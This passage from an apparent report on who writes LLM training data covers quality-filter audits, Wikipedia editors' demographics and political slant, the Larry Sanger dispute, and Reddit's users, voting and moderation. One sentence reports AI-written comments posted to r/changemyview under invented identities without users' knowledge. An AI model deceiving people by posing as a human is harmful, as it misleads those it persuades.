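*AboutMe* examines individual authors more directly. Its researchers took 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and picked another page at random from each. They extracted the owner's interests, occupation and country from the "about" page when it gave them, then ran ten filters on the other page. Five filters scored how closely the page resembled a reference text, one applied hand-written rules about things like length and repetition, and four tested whether the page was in English.

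For filters that give scores, the researchers simulated a strict policy that keeps only the top 10 percent of pages and a lenient one that removes only the bottom 10 percent. An occupation that fared no better or worse than average would show about 10 percent in both columns below.

| Positive examples | Most often kept under the strict policy | Most often removed under the lenient policy |
|---|---|---|
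| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
| Reddit-linked pages | Game developers 43%, game designers 39% | Home inspectors 31%, residential specialists 27% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
| Wikipedia | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |

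A quality filter's positive examples affect whose pages it keeps. Pages by software engineers and data scientists scored well when the positive examples were Reddit-linked pages, and pages by composers and conductors scored well when they were Wikipedia articles. Under all five similarity filters, pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, although the relationship was weak.

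Most of this seems to come from subject matter. In regressions that compared several characteristics at once, topic often had a stronger effect on the scores than region or whether the site belonged to an individual or an organisation. A home inspector's site is probably a short advertisement, so discarding it may lose very little of what home inspectors think. The researchers expected organisations to score higher than individuals because organisations can afford editors, but they found the reverse. Businesses often had short, repetitive pages that listed products.

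Differences between regions came largely from the English tests. One test was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from a site associated with Eastern Asia as a page from a site associated with Northern Europe. Names of products, people and places can lower an English paragraph's score on such a test, and some pages do mix languages. Sites from Asia got the lowest scores on all four English tests, even after the researchers accounted for topic. The researchers found no significant relationship between a country's economic output and its filter scores. Every site in the study had already passed a lenient English test, so the sample excludes pages that an early language filter would have removed.

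### Evidence on newer filters

Both audits examined filters that developers used between 2020 and 2023, before ELI5 answers and chatbot text became common positive examples. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters, including the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers, on web pages in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and on pages in the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their positive examples, although one might expect formal reference text to exclude the most dialect.

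The finished datasets show a similar pattern. Deas and colleagues' software identified African American Language in 0.03 percent of a sample from FineWeb and in 0.0009 percent of FineWeb-Edu, the part that passes the educational filter. These figures are rough. When three speakers of African American Language checked texts the software had picked out of another web dataset, they found features of it in fewer than half. They also thought that about half of the texts with those features were probably not written by native speakers. The study therefore measures how filtering affects the language, and gives only indirect evidence about how it affects authors who speak it.

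Other recent audits also do not examine who wrote the text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) audits filters that target slurs, sexual vocabulary and toxic language. It reports that similarity filters removed 11.2 to 44.6 percent of named-entity mentions in its sample, while a list of sexual vocabulary removed 1 to 4.2 percent. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) labels the pages in FineWeb by region and cultural topic and finds that coverage differs between regions by a factor of more than a hundred, but it does not isolate the effect of a quality filter.

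No published audit appears to have tested how authors' backgrounds relate to scores from the classifier behind Olmo 3, or from any other quality filter from 2025 or 2026. The older results may not apply to current filters because the positive examples have changed. The words "I" and "you" lowered an article's score under GPT-3's filter, but they are common in Reddit answers and chatbot conversations, so they might raise it now. An advantage for educated writers seems more likely to have survived, especially in FineWeb-Edu, since people whose work involves explaining things write a lot of educational text.

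### Similar style and similar values

Developers use these filters because they improve model performance. In one set of DCLM experiments with models of the same size, accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test ranged from 35 to 44 percent depending on details of the filter. Li and colleagues' final model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B across 53 tasks after training with 6.6 times less computing power. The researchers also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in picking good training data, so replacing the classifier with a representative panel of readers might well produce a worse model. But a filter that raises test scores can also narrow the range of people a model learns from, and these tests were not designed to detect that narrowing.

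*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) questions whether such filters find text that resembles the positive examples. It argues that they favour whatever is furthest from the ordinary web, and so in effect also select among the positive examples themselves. If the filters mainly remove junk, it should matter less which community wrote the reference text, because almost any well-written text would help to identify spam. This is probably right about the worst pages but less convincing for the best ones, since *AboutMe* found that changing the reference text could move game developers or sopranos to the top, and the top pages are the ones repeated in Olmo 3's training.

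A page that resembles Wikipedia or a newspaper in style may still contradict what their writers believe. Gururangan and colleagues' rebuilt filter scored an article 0.93 even though it claimed that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death. Across thousands of articles, they found no significant difference in scores between news sites with high and low ratings for factual reliability. These filters are therefore poor at screening out views that Wikipedia's editors or Reddit's users would reject.

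Values could still enter indirectly if the favoured style is more common among people with particular views. On the invented home repair site, 70 percent of graduates' text favours stricter building rules, compared with 40 percent of everyone else's. If the two groups write equal amounts, 55 percent of all the text favours stricter rules before filtering. If a filter is then one and a half times as likely to keep graduates' text, keeping 12 percent of it and 8 percent of the rest, graduates supply 60 percent of what remains, and the share favouring stricter rules rises by only three points, to 58 percent.

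Repeating the top pages could make the shift larger, and so could a filter that treats opinions within each group differently. Nobody has measured how much a current quality filter shifts the values expressed in web text. The Allen Institute has published both Olmo 3's web pool and the classifier that scored it, so researchers could measure this now.

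## Who writes Wikipedia, and what values show in it

Wikipedia articles are a small part of recent training mixtures, but the site's editors also influence training through quality filters and rewritten text. In *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (NPOV stands for "neutral point of view"), Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) report that hundreds of thousands of volunteers edit the site every month. These volunteers write more than 300 language editions, each with its own community and rules.

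### What surveys show about the editors

The Wikimedia Foundation surveys active editors across its projects every two years. In spring 2024, 80 percent of respondents identified as men, 14 percent as women and 5 percent as gender diverse, according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025). Respondents could choose more than one answer. The Foundation sent out its next survey on 16 April 2026, but the project page for *Community Insights 2026* listed no results in June. The table adds figures for earlier years from Wiki Education's *Diversifying Wikipedia’s U.S. editors* (2023) and *Wikidata Community Survey 2021* (2021).

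| Survey | Men | Women | Gender diverse | Preferred not to say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 87% | 12% | under 2% | – |
| 2022 | 80% | 13% | 4% | 4% |
| 2024 | 80% | 14% | 5% | 4% |

Women's share of editors rose by only two points in four years. Men's share of editors is about 1.6 times their share of the world's population, while women's is about 0.3 times theirs. Some of the imbalance already exists among Wikipedia's readers, about two-thirds of whom are men, according to The Signpost (2024), the site's volunteer-run newspaper. Relative to their shares of readers, the ratios are 1.2 for men and 0.4 for women.

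The gender gap varies somewhat by country and language. Women are 16 to 18 percent of editors in the United States. StoryData's *Wiki... Women?* puts them at around 20 percent in the Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque editions. According to Wiki Education's *Changing the face of Wikipedia* (2021), the Foundation first asked American editors about race for its 2021 report and concluded that Black and Hispanic people were "severely underrepresented". White and Asian American editors were overrepresented.

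Editors are also highly educated. In the Wikimedia Foundation's *Community Insights/2018 Report/Contributors* (2018), 85 percent had some education beyond secondary school, and the most active editors had slightly more than the rest. Educated people therefore probably make up an even larger share of contributions than of editors. The data on age is older. In the Foundation's 2011 survey, just over half of editors were under 30, but many of them have since left or reached their forties.

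Edits are a better guide to where contributors live than questionnaires. Graham, Straumann and Hogan (2015) estimated that about 45 percent of edits to articles about places came from the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Italy. Those five countries had roughly 8 percent of the world's population, so their share of these edits was between 5 and 6 times their share of population. This imbalance is much larger than the one between men and women.

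### Correcting for who answers

Women who edit Wikipedia may be less willing than men to answer surveys, which would then understate their numbers. *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited* (Hill and Shaw, 2013) estimates this error by comparing two surveys that included readers. The first, in 2008, was open to anyone on the site, and 39.9 percent of the American readers who took it were women. Within two months, the Pew Research Center asked a random sample of American adults about Wikipedia, and about 49 percent of the readers in that sample were women. Women readers were evidently less likely than men to take the open survey.

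A simplified version of the correction uses gender alone. It multiplies the reported odds that an editor is a woman by the factor that would make the two reader surveys agree:

corrected odds = reported odds × (0.49 / 0.51) ÷ (0.399 / 0.601)

Women made up 17.8 percent of American editors in the open survey, and this formula raises the figure to about 24 percent. Hill and Shaw also adjusted for traits such as age and education, and arrived at 22.7 percent. Their estimate for editors worldwide rose from 12.7 to 16.1 percent.

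The method assumes that whatever discouraged women readers from answering the survey also discouraged women editors, but nobody has checked this. The Foundation now emails a sample of editors and weights their replies, so the bias may have changed. If it were still as large as in 2008, correcting for it would raise the 2024 figure from 14 percent to about 18 percent, which would still leave a large gap.

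### A small minority writes most of the text

Matei and Britt (2017), in *Structural Differentiation in Social Media*, studied Wikipedia's first ten years and found that 1 percent of editors had produced about 77 percent of the content. A random sample of 3,734 contributors (the number who answered the 2018 survey) would include only about 37 people from that group. An estimate of women's share among those 37 would have a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. Surveying only active editors reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

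In *WP:Clubhouse?*, Lam and colleagues (2011) found that among people who began editing in 2009 and declared a gender in their account settings, women were 16 percent of editors but made only 9 percent of edits. If the same ratio held in 2024, women's 14 percent share of editors would correspond to about 8 percent of edits, or 10 percent if their true share of editors was 18 percent. These figures are rough, since one edit can add a comma or a whole article. StoryData describes research in which many women stopped editing within weeks, but the most active women tended to write longer texts than men, so counting edits may understate how much of the text women wrote.

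Sometimes the main author is a program. Lsjbot, written by the Swedish physicist Sverker Johansson, created most of the millions of articles in the edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. A survey of Cebuano editors or a census of Cebuano speakers would reveal little about where that text came from.

### What is known of editors' politics and values

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how Wikipedia's editors vote. Jimmy Wales, who co-founded the site, guessed in 2006 that they were slightly more liberal than the American public because English speakers in other countries are, but admitted he had no data. Johnson and colleagues regard the survey in Shi and colleagues' *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019) as the best attempt since. The researchers approached 500 editors, and 118 replied. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points,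 and the editors who didn't reply may differ from those who did.

Some editors display boxes on their user pages declaring a party or an ideology. In *Jointly They Edit*, Neff and colleagues (2013) studied editors who had declared themselves Democrats or Republicans, and found that they didn't avoid working with the other side. But editors who declare their politics differ considerably from other registered users, so the ratio of Democratic to Republican boxes can't be used to estimate the politics of everyone else. The articles an editor works on are also a poor guide. A politician's critics may edit the article about them as often as admirers do, and topics correlate only weakly with stated ideology.

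The evidence about other values is somewhat better. In the Foundation's *Editor Survey Report April 2011* (2011), about seven in ten editors said they contributed partly because they believed in sharing knowledge freely. Dang Nguyen, Dejean and Jullien (2018) had editors of the French edition play a game in which one person divides a sum of money with a stranger. Most were inclined to split it equally, and this was more common among the more committed editors. People who give away their work probably care more than average about openness and public goods, but this evidence doesn't show what they think about taxes or abortion.

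### How values can enter neutral text

Johnson and colleagues divide Wikipedia's neutrality rule into tone, which means avoiding loaded language, and due weight, which concerns how much space each view gets. An article can be negative about its subject and still comply if the reliable sources are negative too. Most researchers have measured tone because software can do it from the article alone, while checking due weight means working out what the article left out.

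Editors have a lot of freedom in choosing subjects. Women were the subject of 15.53 percent of biographies in the English edition when editors first measured the share, according to The Wikipedian's *The Top 10 Wikipedia Stories of 2024*. After years of organised effort, the share passed 20 percent in 2024. Much of the gap exists because fewer sources about women were published in the past. Reagle and Rhue (2011) tried to isolate the editors' part in it by comparing Wikipedia with *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Wikipedia had more articles about women in total, but the biographies that Britannica had and Wikipedia lacked were disproportionately about women.

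Deletion decisions may add to this. Tripodi (2021), in *Ms. Categorized*, found that women were the subjects of less than 19 percent of biographies but more than a quarter of those that editors nominated for deletion. Other researchers have not found the same bias in deletions, and Johnson and colleagues call the evidence mixed. In the best-known count by region, which covers places rather than people, Graham, Hale and Stephens (2011) found that 84 percent of articles tagged with a location were about Europe or North America.

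Editors also decide, case by case, which publications count as reliable. A page called Perennial Sources summarises their verdicts on the publications they argue over most. At the time of Johnson and colleagues' review, editors accepted *HuffPost* except on politics, and *Forbes* only when staff had written the article. Yang and Colavizza (2024) matched 29 million citations in the English edition to outside ratings of news outlets, and found a moderate but consistent tilt towards liberal outlets. The tilt remained when they took the outlets' factual reliability into account. This is the best evidence that something besides accuracy affects which sources editors choose, though the researchers could find a political rating for only 16.6 percent of the citations and a reliability rating for only 10.4 percent.

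Values can also affect wording even when every statement is true. Wagner and colleagues (2015), in *It's a Man's Wikipedia?*, found that an English biography mentioning a divorce was 4.4 times as likely to be about a woman as about a man. Kalla and Aronow (2015) added accurate, sourced facts, both flattering and unflattering, to articles about sitting US senators. Editors removed the unflattering facts more often and more quickly, regardless of the senator's party. The pattern disappeared for retired and dead senators, which suggests that people with an interest in the senators' reputations were watching the articles.

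When editors disagree, the result depends partly on who stays in the argument. Steinsson (2023) traced how English Wikipedia came to oppose pseudoscience and conspiracy theories more firmly. Editors sympathetic to fringe views lost early disputes over ambiguous rules, and many of them left. The remaining editors interpreted the rules more strictly. By his account, the same process made the site more reliable and gave it a reputation for leaning liberal.

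Small Wikipedia editions are easier for a group to take over. From 2011 to 2020 a group of far-right nationalists controlled the Croatian edition, which in 2013 had 466 active editors and 27 administrators. They played down the crimes of the country's wartime fascist regime until Wikipedia banned them in 2021. A developer who added Croatian text to training data for linguistic diversity could have included those articles without knowing it.

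### Measurements of political slant

The longest-running measurements come from Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu at Harvard Business School. They borrowed a method that Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) had developed for newspapers, which starts from phrases that one party in Congress uses more than the other. Democrats were more likely to talk about "civil rights" and Republicans about "border security". For each phrase p, a regression across members of Congress gives a baseline frequency a and a slope b, which measures how quickly use of the phrase rises as members become more Republican. The slant of a text is then

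slant = Σ bₚ (fₚ − aₚ) ÷ Σ bₚ²

where fₚ is how often the phrase appears in that text. A higher value means that the text's vocabulary is closer to that of Republicans.

In *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), Greenstein and Zhu applied the method to 28,382 articles on US politics as they stood in January 2011. The earliest articles leaned Democratic, and the average moved towards neutral over the decade. Individual articles changed little, and most of the movement came from new articles with the opposite slant. About 60 percent of the articles contained none of the phrases, so the index doesn't measure their slant.

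The pair later compared about 4,000 articles with their counterparts in *Britannica*. Wikipedia's were more slanted overall and leaned more Democratic, but the difference was smaller for articles with more revisions. This fits the idea that a large crowd corrects itself, but heavily revised articles also differ in subject and age, so the comparison can't prove that revision narrowed the difference. Wikipedia's articles were also much longer, which gave them more chances to include a partisan phrase. Johnson and colleagues attribute the difference in slant mainly to length and range of topics, and little of it to tone. Articles on immigration leaned Republican, which shows another weakness of measuring slant by phrases, since it is hard to write about illegal immigration without using the phrase "illegal immigration".

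Krebs, Oeberst and von der Beck (2023) used a different method, comparing articles on controversial topics across several encyclopedias, and found that Wikipedia was not significantly more slanted than *Britannica*. Conservapedia, which is openly conservative, and RationalWiki, which campaigns against pseudoscience, were more one-sided and used more moral language.

David Rozado's *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, measured sentiment in Wikipedia paragraphs that mentioned any of 1,628 politically charged terms, mostly names of politicians, journalists and institutions. An OpenAI language model labelled each mention positive, neutral or negative. Right-leaning figures tended to appear in more negative contexts than left-leaning ones, a difference Rozado described as mild to moderate. The difference appeared among groups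 such as US politicians and journalists but not among British members of parliament or American think tanks.

Rozado then looked for the same pattern in OpenAI's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Names of left-leaning figures were closer to positive words than names of right-leaning figures, and he suggested that Wikipedia's bias might be carrying over into OpenAI's models. The two patterns do resemble each other, but that is weak evidence that one came from the other. The embeddings could have picked up the same associations from newspapers and forums, and the model used to score Wikipedia's sentiment was itself almost certainly trained on Wikipedia. A sentiment score also doesn't distinguish an editor's choice of a harsh word from an accurate report of a criminal conviction. To separate the two, a researcher would have to compare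 each article with the sources it cites.

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's language model, launched in October 2025. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares its biographies of 1,614 politicians with Wikipedia's, as of November 2026. In one example, both sites report that Mike DeWine, Ohio's Republican governor, signed a law restricting abortion, but Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A classifier trained on political text put the probability that the author supports conservatives at almost 1 for Grokipedia's sentence and almost 0 for Wikipedia's, so a few true words can greatly affect such a measure.

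Earlier comparisons found Grokipedia's framing further to the right than Wikipedia's, though *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites earlier work in which both encyclopedias mostly used left-leaning framings and differed only modestly. Neither is a neutral standard for judging the other, but the pair is useful for training experiments because they cover the same subjects with different slants.

Together, these measurements indicate a modest left-of-centre lean in the English edition's coverage of American politics. The estimated size of the lean depends on the method, and much of the evidence is more than a decade old. Pretraining datasets contain recent copies of Wikipedia, so a current measurement would be more useful than another analysis of text from 2011.

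### The political dispute

Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Wales and left in 2002, is its best-known critic. In autumn 2025 he published "Nine Theses" for reforming the site (The Signpost, *Larry Sanger returns with "Nine Theses on Wikipedia"; WMF publishes transparency report*, 2025). According to DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, he wants Wikipedia to have its most powerful editors give their real names, end what he calls source blacklists, and allow competing articles on the same subject with openly declared viewpoints. He argues that politics rather than accuracy explains why editors accept CNN and *The Washington Post* but avoid *The Federalist* and *The Epoch Times*.

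Republicans in Congress have taken up Sanger's argument. In an October 2025 letter, Senator Cruz quoted Sanger as saying that most editors are biased against "conservatism, traditional religiosity, and minority perspectives on science and medicine", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sen. Cruz Says Wikipedia Has ‘Left-Wing Bias’* (2025). Complaints about coverage of Israel come from both parties. In May 2025, the Democrat Debbie Wasserman Schultz and 22 other members of Congress wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation about antisemitism and coordinated editing.

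In August 2025 the House Oversight Committee (2025) demanded that the Wikimedia Foundation hand over internal studies of bias and the names, IP addresses and activity logs of editors whom Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee had disciplined. Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025) argued that the First Amendment bars Congress from investigating a private website's editorial decisions. JNS's *Six weeks after deadline, House panel still awaits bias, Jew-hatred materials* reported that the Foundation was still talking to the committee but had not satisfied the request.

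Defenders reply that the critics misunderstand the site's purpose. Jacob Rogers, a Foundation lawyer quoted in *Ted Cruz doesn’t seem to understand Wikipedia, lawyer for Wikimedia says*, pointed out that volunteers write the articles and set the editorial rules in public, and that readers can check the citations. Johnson and colleagues, four of whom (including Rogers) work for the Foundation, add that an encyclopedia can only cover what reliable sources have already published, so if newspapers ignore or slant a story, Wikipedia will too. They also cite research finding that slanted articles attract editors with opposing views and that politically mixed groups produce better articles.

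The defence is convincing about individual editors, since a liberal can summarise a source as accurately as a conservative. It is weaker about sources, because editors choose them, and Yang and Colavizza's finding suggests that reliability doesn't fully explain the choice. The origin of a slant makes little difference to a language model, which is trained on the same sentence either way, but it matters a great deal for deciding whose values the sentence reflects. If the defenders are right, Wikipedia passes on the outlook of journalists and academics more than that of the volunteers who summarise them, and a survey of editors would not measure that outlook.

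On 22 June 2026, the community banned Sanger from editing. Bri, Smallbones and colleagues (2026) report in *An exclusive club* that editors accused him of using his 90,000 followers on X to recruit support for a new group, WikiProject Intellectual Diversity. Many also feared that he was encouraging people to expose editors' identities. Sanger denies improper canvassing. He told Bandler (2026), in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*, that the project was meant to protect "currently disfavoured views and groups", and called the process a "kangaroo court". In their survey of the press, *Battle for a soul*, Bri and Smallbones (2026) note that the *New York Post*'s editorial board took the ban as evidence that fanatics had taken control.

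Some loyal editors concede part of the criticism. Britta Gustafson, who began editing in Wikipedia's first months, defended the ban on Techdirt and argued that the existing rules already allow balanced articles for anyone willing to do the research. But she described glaring gaps in neutrality and sourcing in the moderately controversial articles she works on, which get less attention than the most popular ones. In the issue of *The Signpost* that reported the ban, a Dutch editor, Lodewijk, complained that rules from the early 2000s are nearly impossible to rewrite. A policy discussion on English Wikipedia counts as well attended if 150 people take part, and the time it takes favours a small group of enthusiasts.

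Sanger continued his campaign after his ban, arguing in late July on Shermer's (2026) podcast *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* that a small group of powerful editors runs the site. Grokipedia's review queue froze around 24 April with more than 13,000 outside suggestions for edits waiting, as Klonick, DiResta and Patja (2026) discussed in August in *Grokipedia’s Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta*. The congressional inquiries do not appear to have published any findings, and there is still no representative survey of Wikipedia editors' politics.

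## Who writes Reddit, and what values show in it

Many people go to Reddit to give their opinions, which Wikipedia's editors are supposed to keep out of articles. The site consists of communities called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/". Users post links, stories or questions, comment on each other's posts, and vote posts and comments up or down. Volunteer moderators run each subreddit under its own rules. Most users write under pseudonyms, so what we know about them comes mainly from surveys of the general public.

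### What surveys show about American users

A quarter of American adults used Reddit in 2026, down one point from the year before, according to *Americans Use YouTube More Than Any Other Social Media* (Bonnett, 2026). The figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,511 adults with a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the drop may be noise. Verasight's *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit* put the share much higher, at 45 percent, in summer 2025. Pew samples home addresses, while Verasight finds some of its respondents through online advertising and text messages, which may attract people who use more websites.

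In Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025), about 40 percent of college graduates used Reddit, compared with 15 percent of adults with no education beyond high school and 26 percent of adults overall. Dividing each group's rate by the overall rate shows that graduates made up about 1.5 times as large a share of Reddit users as of all adults, while the less educated group made up about 0.6 times its share.

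Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025) gives a fuller profile, but only of people who regularly get news on Reddit. The population shares below are approximate.

| Group | Share of Reddit's regular news readers | Share of US adults | Overrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 67% | 49% | 1.4 |
| Women | 32% | 51% | 0.6 |
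| Aged 18 to 29 | 39% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Aged 65 and over | 2% | 22% | 0.1 |
| College graduates | 41% | 36% | 1.1 |
| White | 54% | 60% | 0.9 |
| Black | 14% | 12% | 1.2 |
| Hispanic | 17% | 17% | 1.0 |
| Asian (English speakers) | 9% | 6% | 1.5 |
| Democrats and leaners | 63% | 46% | 1.4 |
| Republicans and leaners | 34% | 46% | 0.7 |

Reddit use varies most by age and much less by race. The news audiences of Reddit and X have the same share of men, but 56 percent of X's are Republicans or lean Republican, so being mostly male doesn't explain why Reddit's audience leans Democratic.

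A model trained on the whole Reddit archive learns from a younger and more male group than current surveys describe, because the archive also contains comments from earlier years. Pew Research Center's *6% of Online Adults are reddit Users* (2013) found that 15 percent of online men under 30 used the site, three times the rate among women of that age. Fortune (2016), citing another Pew survey, reported that about 70 percent of users were men and 56 percent were under 30. An undated Pew table, *Who uses YouTube, WhatsApp and Reddit*, shows that 23 percent of men and 12 percent of women used Reddit. The overall rate in that table, 18 percent, matches the rate Pew recorded in 2021.

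### Readers in other countries

On an earnings call, Reddit (2026) said that it had nearly 500 million weekly users, 200 million of them in the United States. Americans are therefore about 40 percent of its users and 4 percent of the world's population, so they are overrepresented by a factor of roughly 10. This is far larger than any gap within the United States. Reddit's *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports faster growth abroad, with daily users up 26 percent over a year in other countries and 7 percent in the United States.

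Those new readers may not be writing much. Reddit (2025) said machine translation into 30 languages was a major reason for its growth abroad, so someone in Brazil can read an American argument in Portuguese without contributing to it. If a web crawler collects the translated page, the American's opinion could end up in the Portuguese part of a training set.

### Who writes the comments

Only people with accounts can post, comment or vote. In the first quarter of 2026, the number of logged-in daily visitors grew by 7 percent, while the number of logged-out visitors grew by 26 percent. Reddit (2026) plans to stop publishing the two figures separately. Search engines bring in many casual visitors, and the company has warned that a fall in search traffic could cut its 130 million daily users by more than a tenth (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m*). A drop of that size might barely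 affect what people write on the site.

Among those who do write, a few produce a large part of the text. In *Understanding the Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2023) followed accounts that had posted toxic comments over 18 months. These made up about 3 percent of active accounts but wrote about a third of all comments, toxic or otherwise, which is about 15 times as many per account as everyone else. People who comment constantly have more chances to write something toxic, so this doesn't mean that hostility makes people prolific.

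Men probably do a larger share of the writing on Reddit than of the reading. Morning Consult found that 63 percent of people who use Reddit several times a week are men, but frequent users are not necessarily frequent writers. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) came closer to measuring the difference in *Disentangling Participation in Online Political Discussions with a Collective Field Experiment*, for which they recruited 520 Americans to discuss politics in private subreddits. This let them observe people who stayed silent as well as those who commented. Women were more likely to stay silent, as were people who found the discussions toxic or disrespectful. The experiment covered only political discussion, and women may write more in communities about other subjects.

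AI now writes some Reddit comments. In 2025 researchers at the University of Zurich admitted to posting more than a thousand AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a debating forum, under invented identities and without telling its users. Nobody knows how much of Reddit's recent text comes from similar accounts.

### How a thread becomes training text

Voting, moderation and dataset builders' choices all remove some comments or make others more prominent. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) published unusually detailed rules for selecting comments in *Dolma*, which describes a 3-trillion-token dataset from the Allen Institute for AI. Reddit supplied 89 billion of those tokens, about 3 percent of the total and some 20 times as much as Wikipedia and Wikibooks combined.

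In a hypothetical thread on r/AmItheAsshole, where strangers judge personal conflicts, a woman asks whether she was wrong to skip her brother's wedding. Fifty thousand people read the thread, and 300 of them write 400 comments. Moderators remove 40 comments for insults and other rule violations. Of the remaining 360, 216 (60 percent) take her side.

Under Reddit's etiquette, people should vote for comments that add to the discussion, not ones they agree with, but many may vote for their own side anyway. Suppose a dispute draws 400 comments, split 60 to 40, and 150 of them receive at least three votes. Of those 150, suppose 105, or 70 percent, support the majority side. Soldaini and colleagues dropped comments with fewer than three votes and comments shorter than 500 characters, which is roughly 80 to 100 words. If 40 comments pass both tests and length is unrelated to the verdict, 28 will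 support the majority side. The dataset would then include a tenth of the comments, split 70 to 30 instead of 60 to 40.

Each remaining comment becomes a separate document, because the developers found that this worked better than keeping threads together. The model is therefore trained on the judgement without the story it refers to, and sarcasm becomes harder to recognise. After 18 hours, a program on the subreddit labels the thread with the verdict in the top-voted comment, so a dataset built from these labels would record that she did nothing wrong and omit the 40 percent who disagreed.

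Votes are a poor measure of careful judgement. For *Consumers and Curators* (2017), Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger recorded the browsing of 309 Reddit users for a year and found that they cast 73 percent of their post votes without opening the post first. In an experiment for *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2017), Glenski and Weninger gave new posts a random vote. A single upvote raised the final score by about 11 percent on average, and a single downvote lowered it by about 5 percent. Chance therefore has some influence on which opinions pass a vote threshold, though it shouldn't favour one side consistently, whereas voters' own preferences can.

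### What moderators remove

In *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues studied 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large subreddits. They trained a separate classifier on each community's removals, then used the classifiers to predict which communities would have removed the same comment. Almost all of them would have removed racist and homophobic abuse, misogynistic slurs and personal attacks. Other rules applied only in groups of communities or in a single one. For example, a joke allowed in one subreddit may break the rules of a history forum where answers need sources.

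Moderators also commonly removed political opinions about Donald Trump, and whether they removed support or criticism depended on the subreddit. *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation* (Huang, Choi and Wan, 2024) found that moderators were more likely to remove comments by users whose politics opposed their own. This bias makes individual communities more uniform. Moderators' politics differ across Reddit, so the bias would not shift the whole site in one direction unless moderators in the larger communities mostly leaned the same way.

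Reddit sometimes closes entire communities. In June 2020 it banned about 2,000 subreddits under a new policy on hate, including r/The_Donald, the largest forum for Trump's supporters, and r/ChapoTrapHouse, a left-wing one. A ban stops new posts but doesn't delete copies in outside archives, so dataset builders have to decide whether to use them. Soldaini and colleagues excluded 26,123 subreddits that Reddit had banned or that carried sexual or otherwise unsuitable material. They did this for safety, but it also removes some of the most partisan writing on the site, probably more of it from the right because r/The_Donald was so active.

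Other dataset builders choose what to include instead of what to leave out. Olmo 3's rewritten questions draw on academic subreddits, and some quality filters are trained on ELI5 answers. These communities have little political argument. Training sets that draw on Reddit can therefore reflect quite different people and opinions.

### The values in the text

The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus is the best-known attempt to label moral language on the site by hand. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) collected 16,123 comments from 12 subreddits about American politics, French politics and everyday moral questions. At least three trained annotators marked each comment for any concern with care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority or purity. These categories come from moral foundations theory, which holds that people weigh these concerns differently.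 American liberals tend to stress care and equality, and conservatives give more weight than liberals to loyalty, authority and purity.

The corpus is useful for training and testing classifiers, but it can't show what Reddit as a whole values. The researchers picked communities where moral language was likely, so the share of comments with a given label doesn't apply to subreddits about cooking or video cards. The labels also record a comment's moral concern but not its position. A comment opposing abortion out of care for the fetus and one supporting access to it out of care for the woman would both count as care.

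Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) covered far more of the site in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*. They trained one classifier to detect whether a post concerned any of Schwartz's values and another to classify the post as for or against that value, then applied both to millions of posts in more than 10,000 subreddits. Posts in r/vegan and r/AbolishTheMonarchy were strongly against conformity. Subreddits for more conservative US states showed more support for tradition. That pattern would be expected if the text reflects its writers' values, and it is some reassurance that the classifiers detect something real. But the results are better for comparing communities than for estimating how much Reddit values tradition, since annotators often disagree about which values a post expresses.

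In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (2025), Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues analysed 369,161 posts and 11 million comments from r/AmItheAsshole. The most common dilemmas concerned what people owe to friends, partners and relatives, and commenters most often condemned dishonesty. A survey of 510 people chosen to match the US population suggested that these findings hold beyond Reddit. This is evidence that an unusual group of writers need not have unusual morals in every respect, but it doesn't extend to countries where people expect different things of, say, adult children.

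### Political lean and opposed communities

Surveys can establish which party users support, but to find out where political writing appears researchers have to examine the comments. For *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, Waller and Anderson (2021) used 5.1 billion comments in 10,000 subreddits over 14 years. They gave each community a list of numbers, v, arranged so that communities with many commenters in common had similar lists. They then took pairs of communities that were alike except in their politics, such as r/democrats and r/Conservative, and averaged the differences between them to get a left–right direction, a. A community's political lean is

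lean = (v · a) ÷ (|v| × |a|)

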